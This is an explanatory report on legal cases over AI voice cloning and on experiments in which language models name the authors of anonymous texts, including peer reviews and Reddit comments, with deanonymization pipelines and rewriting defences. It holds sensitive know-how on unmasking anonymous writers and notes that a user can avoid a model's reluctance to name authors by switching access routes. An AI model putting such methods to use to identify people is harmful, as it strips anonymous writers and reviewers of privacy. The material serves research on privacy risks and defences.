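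OpenAI's results apply only to the 2024 model. Since then, MiniMax and other developers have sold the ability that OpenAI restricted. More recent complaints concern people who were never part of the conversation. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports on lawsuits by audiobook narrators and others who say that companies used their voices to develop AI. David Greene, a former host on the US radio network NPR, is suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge has let the case proceed. This means that Greene's allegations would support a legal claim if true, but the judge has not yet decided whether they are.

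### Lehrman v. Lovo

A New York case gives a more detailed account of how a company came to sell an imitation of someone's voice. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, which sells Genny, software that reads text aloud in a choice of voices. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025), the ruling on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, sets out the actors' allegations, which the judge had to presume true at that stage.

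Lovo hired both actors anonymously through the freelance website Fiverr. It paid Sage $400 in 2019 for what it described as test scripts for radio advertisements, and paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings it said were for research only. In 2023 the actors listened to a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling this voice as "Kyle Snow" and one like Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings and had permission to do so.

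The actors made separate copyright claims about training and output. They alleged that Lovo had used their recordings to train Genny in general, as well as to make the two voices. Judge Oetken dismissed the training claim because they hadn't explained, even in broad terms, what training is or how it works, but he let them try again. He also dismissed the output claim, because US copyright law protects a recording against copying but not against new recordings that imitate it, and the actors didn't allege that Genny could reproduce their original recordings.

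The judge allowed the actors' claim under New York's civil rights law, which forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. He held that the law covers digital clones. He also found that Lovo's advertising and statements from industry professionals were enough, at that stage, to support the claim that people could recognise the actors. Claims for breach of contract and over Lovo's use of one of Sage's actual recordings also went ahead. The case was still before Oetken on August 31, 2026, according to the lawsuit map in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026).

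Lovo's letter is strong evidence that the two voices came from the actors' recordings. It doesn't show whether Lovo stored the voices in fine-tuned weights, an embedding or a reference recording. The ruling also doesn't establish that Genny's shared weights retained anything of either person. Lovo said it had withdrawn both voices, which the actors dispute. Even if it had, traces could remain in the model. Nobody has yet tested for such traces in court.

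In Japan, the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued over a TikTok account that had narrated more than 180 videos in a voice like his. The defendant argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely sounded like Tsuda. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the court recognised a right to one's voice and treated deliberate commercial exploitation of its appeal as an infringement. Because such a right depends on resemblance and use, a court can rule for an actor without determining whether a model was trained on the actor's recordings.

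### How often, and by what route

Piper's checks are good evidence that a commercial chatbot can name a writer from an unpublished draft, but successes that people choose to publish can't show how often this happens. A writer who gets their own name back has a more interesting story than one who gets a stranger's. Forty successes could come from 2,000 writers if the model is right for 2% of them, or from 80 writers if it is right for half, and a reader who sees only the successes can't tell which. *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (Gwern, 2023), a reading list that was still growing in 2026, includes several such reports, with titles like "Automated Deanonymization is Here".

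Piper and McArdle, who report successes, have also published far more under their own names than most people, so their results don't apply to somebody with a few old forum posts. Piper's failed tests with her friends suggest that the amount of public writing matters, but a handful of friends is too small a sample to show how much is needed.

A single right answer also can't show whether the model relied on style, subject matter or a short list of likely names. To find out, a tester has to choose the writers in advance, count every wrong answer, and include people who write about the same subjects. Desai and colleagues did part of this in the controlled study that followed.

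## Experiments in which language models name the author of a text

Desai and colleagues assembled 18,677 texts by several thousand people, many of them little known, and asked five models who had written each one.

### Texts the models could not have copied

A model might name the author of a published essay only because it has memorised the essay with its byline, which would not show that it can recognise a person. The researchers therefore used only unpublished or very recently posted texts.

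Most of the unpublished texts are peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge papers submitted for publication. The largest set contains 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers don't sign their reports. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had access to them because he had been the conference's program co-chair. He ran these experiments alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews. A second set contains 398 reviews that four of his co-authors and two doctoral students wrote for 26 conferences and workshops.

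The recent texts come from four public sources:

- 1,559 reviews from 47 journals that publish peer reviews, in disciplines outside AI
- 120 papers on language processing
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors
- 1,258 comments of at least 200 words from Reddit, a discussion site where people post under usernames.

Developers announce a "knowledge cutoff" for each model, but it generally covers only pre-training, and later training may include newer material. The researchers therefore took only texts posted after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which makes the results for that model the cleanest. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, about ten days after the collection ended. Its cutoff is June 2026, so the recent texts are too new for its pre-training but may have been included in its later training. The unpublished reviews don't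 have this problem with any model.

Before testing, the researchers removed bylines, affiliations, acknowledgements and author biographies, and dropped any Reddit comment that contained its author's username. They left in writers' references to their own work and checked separately how much these revealed about the author. They sent the texts through the API because, in an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quoted the account holder's email address when it named that person as the author.

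An answer counted as correct only if the name or username matched, ignoring differences in titles, accents and punctuation. For papers, naming any co-author counted. For the ICML reviews, the researchers also accepted abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names, which raised Fable's score from 50.2% to 55.5%.

### Accuracy by model and kind of text

The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right author. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are the two Claude models, Argon belongs to Google's Gemini 4 family, Sol is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

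| Texts | Fable | Opus | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Six people's private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML result also addresses one doubt about Piper's tests, that a model may fall back on a few prolific names. Fable named the right reviewer for roughly 8,400 reviews, and the average reviewer had written between four and five, so its correct answers must cover many hundreds of people.

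An author who wants to unmask the reviewer of a rejected paper can usually use more than the text of the review. ICML publishes a list of its reviewers. When the researchers gave Fable the 3,672 names on that list, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Fable therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have. A random pick from the list would be right about once in 3,700 tries.

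People do much worse than models at this kind of task. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, studied the case in which a reviewer has a few guesses about who wrote an anonymous paper. Given a small amount of scientific text and candidates who worked in closely related areas, models chose the right author 42% of the time and human researchers 11%. A reviewer who checks a report by eye for signs of its author may therefore miss much of what a model can use.

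The two Claude models did worst on the journal reviews, partly because machines wrote many of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable named the reviewer for 3.5% of these, for 24% of the reviews labelled mixed, and for 45% of those labelled human. For papers, the rates were 13%, 41% and 85% respectively. Replacing a person's prose with a machine's seems to remove much of what identifies the person. But reviewers who use a chatbot to write may also leave it some of the thinking, and they may be less well known, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of prose.

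Averages over texts also overstate the risk to an average person, since active writers contribute more texts and are easier to name. Fable identified the user behind 31% of the Reddit comments, but its accuracy is 24% if every user counts equally, and it named only 26% of the users even once. Accuracy also varied widely between forums. It was 79% in the forum on the C++ programming language and 13% in one where anthropologists answer questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may train more heavily on programming forums because these improve a model's coding. Another possible reason is that a few regulars write most of the long comments in a specialised forum. A model that recognised the forum and named its most prolific member would then often be right without recognising anyone's style.

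#### The length of the text

Longer texts were easier to attribute, most clearly among the journal reviews and the stories. The stories ranged from 181 words to nearly 21,000. Fable named the author for 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000. These groups are small, and they may differ in more than length, since very short fiction may come more often from little-known writers.

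Among the private reviews, Fable identified the writers of 68% of the ordinary reviews and 31% of the meta-reviews, shorter reports in which a senior researcher sums up the other reviews. All of the meta-reviews came from two people, so a lack of public writing is unlikely to explain the gap. A summary of other people's opinions probably also has less room for the writer's own. Still, very little text may be enough to identify a heavily published writer, since Claude once recognised McArdle from 124 words.

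### How far to trust a confident answer

The researchers also asked for a confidence level with each name, and for the strongest models this separated right answers from wrong ones. Being right 31% of the time can therefore be useful even to someone who needs to know which answers are right. The following figures pool the public texts.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Share of answers stated at 25% or more | Accuracy of those answers |
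|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17% | 27% | 25% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | 72% | 7% |

If someone submits 1,000 of these texts to Fable and discards every answer with a stated confidence below 25%, about 250 names remain, and about 217 of them are correct. The 750 discarded answers contain only about 53 more correct names. Only 0.3% of all Fable's answers were both wrong and stated with a confidence of 80% or more.

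However, Fable's percentages can't be read as probabilities. It once correctly named a reviewer in *Nature Sustainability* with a stated confidence of 27%, which most readers would take for a weak guess. DeepSeek, by contrast, gave high confidence to names that were nearly always wrong. Anyone given a name by a chatbot therefore needs to know how well that model's stated confidence has matched its accuracy.

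The researchers ran Fable on the Reddit comments five times, and overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Only 404 of 1,240 comments received the same username every time, but 310 of those usernames (77%) were correct. Wrong answers tended to change from one run to the next, so agreement between runs is a sign that an answer is right.

Accuracy here is measured only on texts that received an answer, but refusals make little difference to the figures. Fable and Opus declined fewer than 2% of all the texts sent through the API. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when they were sent through Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. In a further test with a sample of reviews and comments, the access route affected refusals more than the wording of the request did. When Fable refused, it most often cited the harm of naming the wrong person. A developer can evidently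 make its model more reluctant to name authors, but at present a user can avoid that reluctance by using a different access route.

### Why the models recognise some writers

Fable listed evidence for each answer. For the *Nature Sustainability* review, it cited the reviewer's self-description as mainly a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of a debate about income and happiness, and British spelling combined with slightly foreign syntax. It attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, citing sentence fragments without subjects, menacing speech without quotation marks, and themes that fit her work.

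Both explanations mix style with content, as most did. In the ICML experiments, correct names tended to come with explanations that cited earlier research or technical reasoning, and wrong names with explanations that focused on the standard format of a review. The researchers had Gemini check 5,414 of the explanations' claims about outside facts against Google Search, and it found support for 96%. As with Piper's chatbots, even a plausible, factually correct explanation may not describe how the model reached the name. Comparing the people whom models can and can't identify gives better evidence of how models reach a name.

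#### Public writing

Fable identified Reddit users much more often when they had written more in public, and fiction writers much more often when they had more ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. For Reddit, the researchers counted each user's posts and comments in the same forum over a year. Fable identified the writer of 2% of comments by users with none, 13% for those with 1 to 50, 33% for 51 to 200, 54% for 201 to 500, and 69% for more than 500. For fiction, it identified the writer of 4% of stories by people without a Goodreads profile, 50% for those with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 stories by those with more than 10,000.

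Seniority had a similar effect among the six people who contributed private reviews. Opus identified the two most senior people from 66% of their ordinary reviews, and the other four from 23%.

#### Asking the model how familiar a name is

Activity and book ratings are only proxies for how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Developers of the leading models don't publish that data, so outsiders can't measure this directly. Desai and colleagues instead gave each model a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, then averaged the ratings from two separate requests. These requests didn't include any of the texts, so a revealing passage couldn't raise the rating.

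The models named people with higher ratings much more often. Fable named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3, with accuracy rising at each rating in between. Opus named the writer for 40 of the 71 stories by people with an average rating of 1.5 or more, but for only 1 of the other 135 stories.

Familiarity also predicted recognition better than any public measure the researchers tried. On Reddit, Opus's familiarity rating separated the accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts. Opus was more familiar with active users, so the two measures partly overlap. But among accounts that posted about equally often, it identified between 17% and 56% of the familiar ones and at most 14% of the others. This is also evidence against the idea that the models simply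 name a forum's most prolific member.

For the ICML reviewers, the researchers searched Dolma, a public collection of training text with about 2.6 trillion tokens, and counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of each reviewer's reviews that Fable attributed correctly. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the two measures rank everyone identically. The correlation was 0.13 for the number of papers a reviewer had written and 0.11 for the number of citations. Dolma isn't Fable's training data, but large collections of web text overlap, and the Dolma count is the closest of the three to a measure of Fable's exposure to each reviewer.

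One model's familiarity rating also predicts whether another model can name the writer. Opus named 35% of the journal reviewers whom Argon rated familiar and 4.5% of the others. If the ratings reflected only Argon's tendency to claim familiarity, they should not predict the success of a competitor's model. Overlap between the two companies' training data would explain the result.

A familiarity rating can't show whether a model has stored a person's habits of phrasing, their research interests, or both. Someone who has written a lot in public has usually revealed a lot of each. The researchers tested topic knowledge separately by asking Opus who works on a subject without showing it the full text. The next section covers that test alongside other attempts to separate style from subject matter.

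#### More reasoning

Current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can set how much. The researchers varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, chosen to cover every level of familiarity. The table shows Fable's accuracy at the lowest and highest settings, grouped by how familiar the model rated each account.

| Fable's average rating of the account | Accuracy at lowest setting | Accuracy at highest setting |
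|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (0 to 0.5) | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar (0.75 to 1.5) | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar (1.75 to 2.5) | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar (2.75 to 3) | 88% | 89% |

Extra reasoning helped most with accounts that Fable rated a little familiar. On the comments that Fable answered at both settings, its accuracy rose from 8.4% to 44.2%. The same group also gained most with Opus (21 percentage points) and Argon (12 points). Fable's group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but three models from two companies showed the same pattern.

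Similarly, other researchers have found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones, presumably because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to retrieve weakly stored information. A model doesn't need this help with an account it rates very familiar, and it has little to retrieve at any reasoning setting about an account that barely appeared in its training data.

#### Identity held in the weights

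Together, these results are strong evidence that the identities come from the models' weights, since each request supplied one new text and no candidate authors. This is especially clear for usernames, because a model might reason from a comment that its writer is a Danish compiler engineer, but it could not produce an arbitrary username unless training had linked that name to the person's comments.

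The ICML reviews were never public, so the models could not have matched them to a stored copy. They must have learned about the reviewers from other writing, probably papers, blog posts and discussions, and what they learned was general enough to apply to a different kind of text. If stylometry mostly detects differences in register, as Grieve argues, a person's style might not carry over from papers to reviews. These results suggest that something identifying does carry over, although for researchers it may often be their subject rather than their phrasing.

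Exposure in training therefore seems to limit who models can name this way. Fable recognised almost none of the people whose names were unfamiliar to it, and nearly everyone with a large readership. But this limit shifts as models improve. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out less than two months apart, and Fable identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments. Some of that gap may come from the researchers' use of each company's default reasoning setting, which is higher for Fable.

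### Imitating someone from a username

A model that has stored enough about a person to recognise them might also be able to write like them. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, but no samples of their writing, and had it write two comments in each user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 and asked which user had written it. They counted an account as successfully imitated if Opus named it for at least one of the two comments.

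The researchers divided the accounts by whether Opus had rated them familiar, and by whether it had identified them from their real comments.

| Identified from real comments? | Rated familiar? | Accounts | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | Yes | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

The contrast between 45% and none is weak evidence that imitation depends on memory, because Opus was also the judge and had failed to identify the 149 people in the last two groups from comments they really wrote. It would probably have failed to identify them from a perfect imitation too, so we can't infer much from the zero about how well Opus can imitate them. The comparison between the first two groups is more informative, because the judge could recognise the real writers in both. In that comparison, the familiar accounts were easier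 to imitate, but the second group has only 31 accounts.

The 45% is also hard to interpret because the same model was both imitator and judge. If Opus knows only that a user complains about slow compilers in nearly every comment, it can write such a complaint and then attribute it to that user, even if the prose sounds nothing like the user to their friends. The imitation may therefore rest on subject matter, or on a caricature that only Opus would recognise. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't show that human readers would attribute the comments to the target. Using a different model as judge would be a stricter test, and using a program trained on each user's real comments would be stricter still.

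#### Imitation from samples

An earlier experiment had much stricter judges and found that models imitated people's writing poorly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) gave models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what a new text should say, then asked them to write that text in the person's style. The 400 people imitated were journalists writing news and ordinary people writing emails, blogs and forum posts. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which were several generations old by late 2026.

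Four methods assessed the results. The first was a program trained on each author's real texts to identify the author of a new one. The second was a program trained to decide whether two texts came from the same person. The third measured how far each text was from the author's usual habits, using features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The fourth was a commercial detector that checked for signs of AI writing. On genuine Reddit posts, the first program placed the right author among its top five guesses out of 100 about 90% of the time. With imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, it did so 36% of the time.

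Even that 36% is partly due to content. When Gemini received the summary but no samples, the program still placed the author in its top five 19% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, because people return to the same subjects. For news articles, the program succeeded 92% of the time with samples and 88% without, so nearly all of the apparent success came from what each journalist covered. The models did better on emails than on blogs and forums. On blogs, the program that compared pairs of texts accepted only 17% to 21% of the imitations as the work of the right person. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

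Wang and colleagues tested imitation from supplied samples, mostly by obscure authors, whereas Opus had only its weights to draw on and did well only with people it already recognised. Opus is also much newer than the models Wang and colleagues tested. Desai and colleagues present their result as a contrast with these older failures, but their test was far easier to pass, since the judge had no genuine writing to compare the imitation with. Nobody has yet tested Opus's imitations from memory with the kind of judges that Wang and colleagues trained, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from better imitation.

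## Separating a writer's style from the subject matter

Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of more than half of the ICML reviews, and it may have recognised them by their style or by their subject matter. A reviewer who asks every author about the same statistical assumption could be recognisable even from a plain summary of the review. This matters to writers who want to stay anonymous, because software can rephrase a text in seconds, but specialists who hide their speciality may have little left to say.

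### Guessing from the topic

Desai and colleagues measured how often a paper's topic alone is enough to identify one of its authors. They took 34 recent papers on language processing that Pangram had labelled human-written, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 either five keywords for each paper or its title and abstract. They asked the model to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem, rather than to say who wrote the paper, and counted an answer as correct if either was a co-author. Opus succeeded for 12% of the papers with the keywords and 53% with the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it succeeded for 76%.

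Five keywords leave too many candidates, but a title and abstract describe a particular problem and approach, which was enough for 18 of the 34 papers. The full text added eight more. Those eight can't be attributed to style alone, because the full text also contains more of the authors' ideas and their references to earlier work. The abstract also reflects the authors' style. With only 34 papers, each success rate could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

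Opus named the reviewer for 2% of 789 public peer reviews when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28% when given the review itself. Thousands of people may be qualified to review a particular paper, so the model needed something the reviewer had contributed. That could be phrasing, but also the reviewer's specific objections or a remark about their own field.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* also supports the importance of topic. Gloire and Mitra gave models only a paper's title and abstract and had them divide their confidence among five possible authors. The researchers then took the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the confidence. This group included the true author 84% of the time when the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields. When the wrong candidates worked on similar problems, the figure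 was 62% or 52%, depending on which database the researchers used to find those candidates.

In the 52% case, the group contained 2.78 of the five candidates on average. A random group of that size would include the true author 56% of the time, so by this measure the model did no better than chance against the closest rivals. Gloire and Mitra conclude that authors leave a "conceptual" signature in how they frame problems, but their results suggest that it mostly identifies a field and weakens when all the candidates work in the same field.

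### Reviewers who cite themselves

A reviewer may also recommend their own papers, which is a clue from content rather than style. Of the 1,559 public reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and 82 of those included the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of the self-citing reviews and 17% of the others.

The accuracy gap between reviews with and without self-citations overstates the effect of the citation itself. Reviewers who cite themselves are probably better known in the subject, and many of the reviews without self-citations were AI-generated. Excluding reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews without self-citations from 12.5% to 24.6%. Self-citations were also too rare to explain most of the successes. Fable correctly identified the reviewer for about 85 reviews with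 a self-citation and about 240 without one, so roughly three-quarters of its correct answers relied on something else.

### Rewriting the prose

In the most direct of the three checks, the researchers had Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify but preserve the meaning. Opus and Argon then tried to name who wrote each rewritten text. The table gives the percentage they named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

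| Texts | Opus, original | Opus, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people's private reviews | 41 | 16 | 41 | 15 |
| Journal reviews | 21 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Reddit comments | 17 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Stories | 20 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Papers | 35 | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Rewriting removed more than 60% of the correct answers for the private reviews, but only about a tenth to a fifth for the stories and papers. Rewriting preserves a paper's method and findings and a story's plot and characters. The private reviews concern machine learning and language processing, which many people could discuss in similar terms, so phrasing may have mattered more for identifying who wrote them. But only six people wrote the reviews, and the habits of one or two could account for much of the drop.

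Well-known authors were hard to disguise. Opus identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting. Some accuracy also remained after rewriting for the chatbot prompts that Patel and colleagues studied.

#### What a drop in accuracy can and can't show

When a rewrite removes a writer's style, the lost and remaining accuracy don't measure the shares that style and content contributed, because clues combine. Picking one author out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits of information. Suppose the subject of a text supplies 10 bits and the phrasing supplies the other 5.6, so that together they identify the author. Without the phrasing, the subject still narrows the field to about 50 people, but a guess among them is right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy falls that far even though the subject supplied nearly two-thirds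 of the information.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a novelist's themes alone are enough to identify them, a model can still do so after a rewrite, even if their prose alone would also have been enough. The small drop for stories therefore doesn't show that the models ignored style.

The rewriting is also imprecise. A model may drop a telling detail or replace a specialist's term with a common one, which removes content. It may keep the order of the argument, which some scholars count as style. The rewritten text also takes on the model's own style, which may make the judge less likely to name any human author. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites researchers who found it hard to transfer a style while preserving content.

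### Matching people by what they say

A system can find people without relying much on their prose. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built one that links a pseudonymous account to another account or a named profile. It works in four stages:

1. A language model condenses a person's posts into a profile, with details such as jobs, places, interests and sometimes writing habits.
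2. The system turns each profile into an embedding and finds the most similar candidates.
3. A model compares the candidates on this shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. The system estimates how reliable each match is and discards the doubtful ones.

The researchers report precision, the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people it matches correctly. Discarding more of the doubtful matches raises precision and lowers recall.

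For the main test, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they used accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, that linked to their owners' LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and asked the system to match them to the profiles. It searched about 89,000 forum accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. Its recall was about 54% at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision, where it made roughly 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%.

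A test with film discussions comes closer to isolating content. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both a general film forum and more specialised ones, and reduced their posts to film reviews with titles, estimated ratings and dates. The system then had to match each person's general posts to their specialised ones. Recall at 90% precision was only 8.5% overall, but it rose from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. These people were recognisable mostly by their taste in films. In a third test, the system matched comments that the same Reddit users had written at least a year apart, and still found about a third of the users at 99% precision.

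Lermen and colleagues say their system relies mainly on content, whereas researchers who study authorship usually try to control for it. The system's summaries can mention how someone writes, so they don't exclude style completely. But summarising hundreds of comments as a list of facts removes most of the sentences that would show the writer's style.

These figures come from closed pools, in which everyone has a match. For open pools, the researchers give a formula for precision:

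precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match. Of those searches, T is the share that return the right person and M is the share that return a wrong one. F is the share of searches without a true match that wrongly return somebody. Suppose T is 0.5, M is 0.05 and F is 0.01. If every search has a true match, precision is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If only one search in 100 has one, precision falls to about 32%, because false matches from the other 99 searches outnumber the correct matches. The operator can restore precision by accepting only the surest matches. The researchers estimate that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of their system could still find about 9% of the people who have one, at 90% precision.

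The real accuracy may be lower, because people who link their accounts publicly probably reveal more than those who try to hide. A separate test used people who had expected anonymity. An AI agent with web search received profiles based on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists about their past research. It appears to have identified nine of them, and it named two others incorrectly. The count is uncertain because the researchers had to check the matches by hand.

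The system usually needs many posts by the same person. But rewriting those posts would probably give little protection, because the new versions would still include details such as the person's employer, city and favourite films.

### Adding stylometry to an agent

A system can also search by content and then compare style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that does this for news articles using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The agent extracts an article's topic, date and likely origin and uses these to look for candidate authors. To compare the article with each candidate's earlier work, it measures features such as word length, sentence length, punctuation and the proportion of words that appear only once. The language model then uses these measurements to judge how likely it is that the candidate wrote the article.

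In the easier of two tasks, the agent had to decide whether a given journalist had written an article, and half of the test articles were by that journalist. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Random guessing would score about 0.5. With 500 earlier articles per journalist, the agent scored 0.83. The language model scored 0.68 when it compared the articles without the measurements, and a comparison of embeddings scored 0.50. Vocabulary measurements alone scored 0.73. The agent's score fell to 0.60 when it had to choose among three journalists and to 0.36 with ten.

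Even the 0.83 may not measure style alone. Journalists write for different outlets and cover different subjects, and both can affect sentence length and vocabulary.

In the harder task, the agent was not given a suspected author. When it had to find candidates on the web, its list of 20 included the true author for only 1.2% of articles, and the full system made no correct identifications. When the researchers supplied a database of journalists and their past work, the list included the true author for 78% of articles, but the agent's first guess was right for only 7.8%.

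When the true author was on the list of 20 candidates, comparing embeddings, which mostly capture topic, ranked that author first 5.1% of the time. This is about the same as picking at random, because the search had already selected candidates by topic. Adding style measurements raised the figure to 12.5%. Style therefore helped the agent slightly in choosing among journalists who write about similar things, but it didn't help when the search left the true author off the list.

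#### Rewriting as a defence

Zhang and Zhang also used the agent to protect authors from being identified. After each comparison, it lists the features that revealed the author, such as a favourite technical term or a typical sentence structure, and a model rewrites the article to change them. Plain paraphrasing lowered the F1 score in the one-journalist task from 0.83 to 0.76, and guided rewriting lowered it to 0.56. In the task without a suspect, the true author was among the agent's top three guesses for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% of the paraphrased articles and 1.2% of the articles rewritten with guidance.

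These results are encouraging for writers, but the researchers tested the rewriting with the same agent that guided it, so an attacker who relies on other clues might do better. They checked that the articles kept their meaning by comparing embeddings, which could miss the loss of a small but important fact. Rewriting also protects only future texts, since whatever a model learned from someone's earlier writing stays in its weights. Writers who use a commercial chatbot for the rewriting have to show it the original.

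### Surface cues in computer code

A model that seems to recognise someone's style may be relying on much cruder cues. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested this in *Style, Not Self* by asking language models to recognise programs written by themselves or by other models. All the programs solved the same set of exercises, so the subject couldn't reveal the author.

When a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, its accuracy depended mainly on which solution was longer. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Most of the models tended to pick the longer, better-documented program as their own, so those that write long programs seemed to recognise their own work, while those that write short ones did worse than chance. When a model had to judge whether it had written a single solution, its accuracy was between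 49% and 58%, where chance is 50%.

The researchers then removed comments and other documentation, replaced variable names with generic ones and standardised the layout, without changing what the programs did. Ten of the 12 results they retested fell to about chance. But a small program trained to tell the authors apart could still do so for most pairs, and was right 93% to 96% of the time when one of the authors was GPT-5. So the code still contained clues that the language models didn't use when asked who wrote it.

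The models also attached the wrong names to styles they could distinguish. An OpenAI model shown one program by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a Gemini model identified Opus's program only 7.8% of the time. It usually attributed the documented program to Claude. That would have made sense for Claude Haiku 4.5, which documented 98% of its solutions, but Opus 4.6 rarely documented any. A model could make the same mistake with people and credit a columnist with any text that fits a caricature of them.

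These results come from short programs and mostly from small or older models, and machines may be easier or harder to tell apart than people. Newer models do much better at attributing prose. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 20% of those by the other eight developers. Every model got the same assignments, so topic can't explain the 98%. Content still contributed, since each model generated its own details. For example, Opus detected that Gemini tends to give characters the same common names.

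### When the subject stays the same

Purpose-built methods give better evidence that human style can be recognised without relying on topic. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small language model on each of eight authors' books, including Jane Austen's and Mark Twain's. They then measured each model's loss, the prediction error that training minimises, on a book it hadn't seen. The model trained on that book's author always had the lowest loss.

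To find out what these models had learned, the researchers trained new ones on altered books. When a single marker replaced every grammatical word, such as "the" or "of", the models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. When the marker replaced all the remaining words and left only the grammatical ones, they distinguished five. When the models were trained only on each word's part of speech, they distinguished three. Both vocabulary and grammatical words therefore helped identify the author, and the models learned to use both through ordinary next-word training.

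The researchers also tested the fifteenth *Oz* book. Its publisher credited the series' creator, L. Frank Baum, but scholars now believe his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, wrote it. Both wrote about the same imaginary country, so subject matter is less of a clue than usual. The model trained on Thompson's *Oz* books predicted the disputed book better than the one trained on Baum's.

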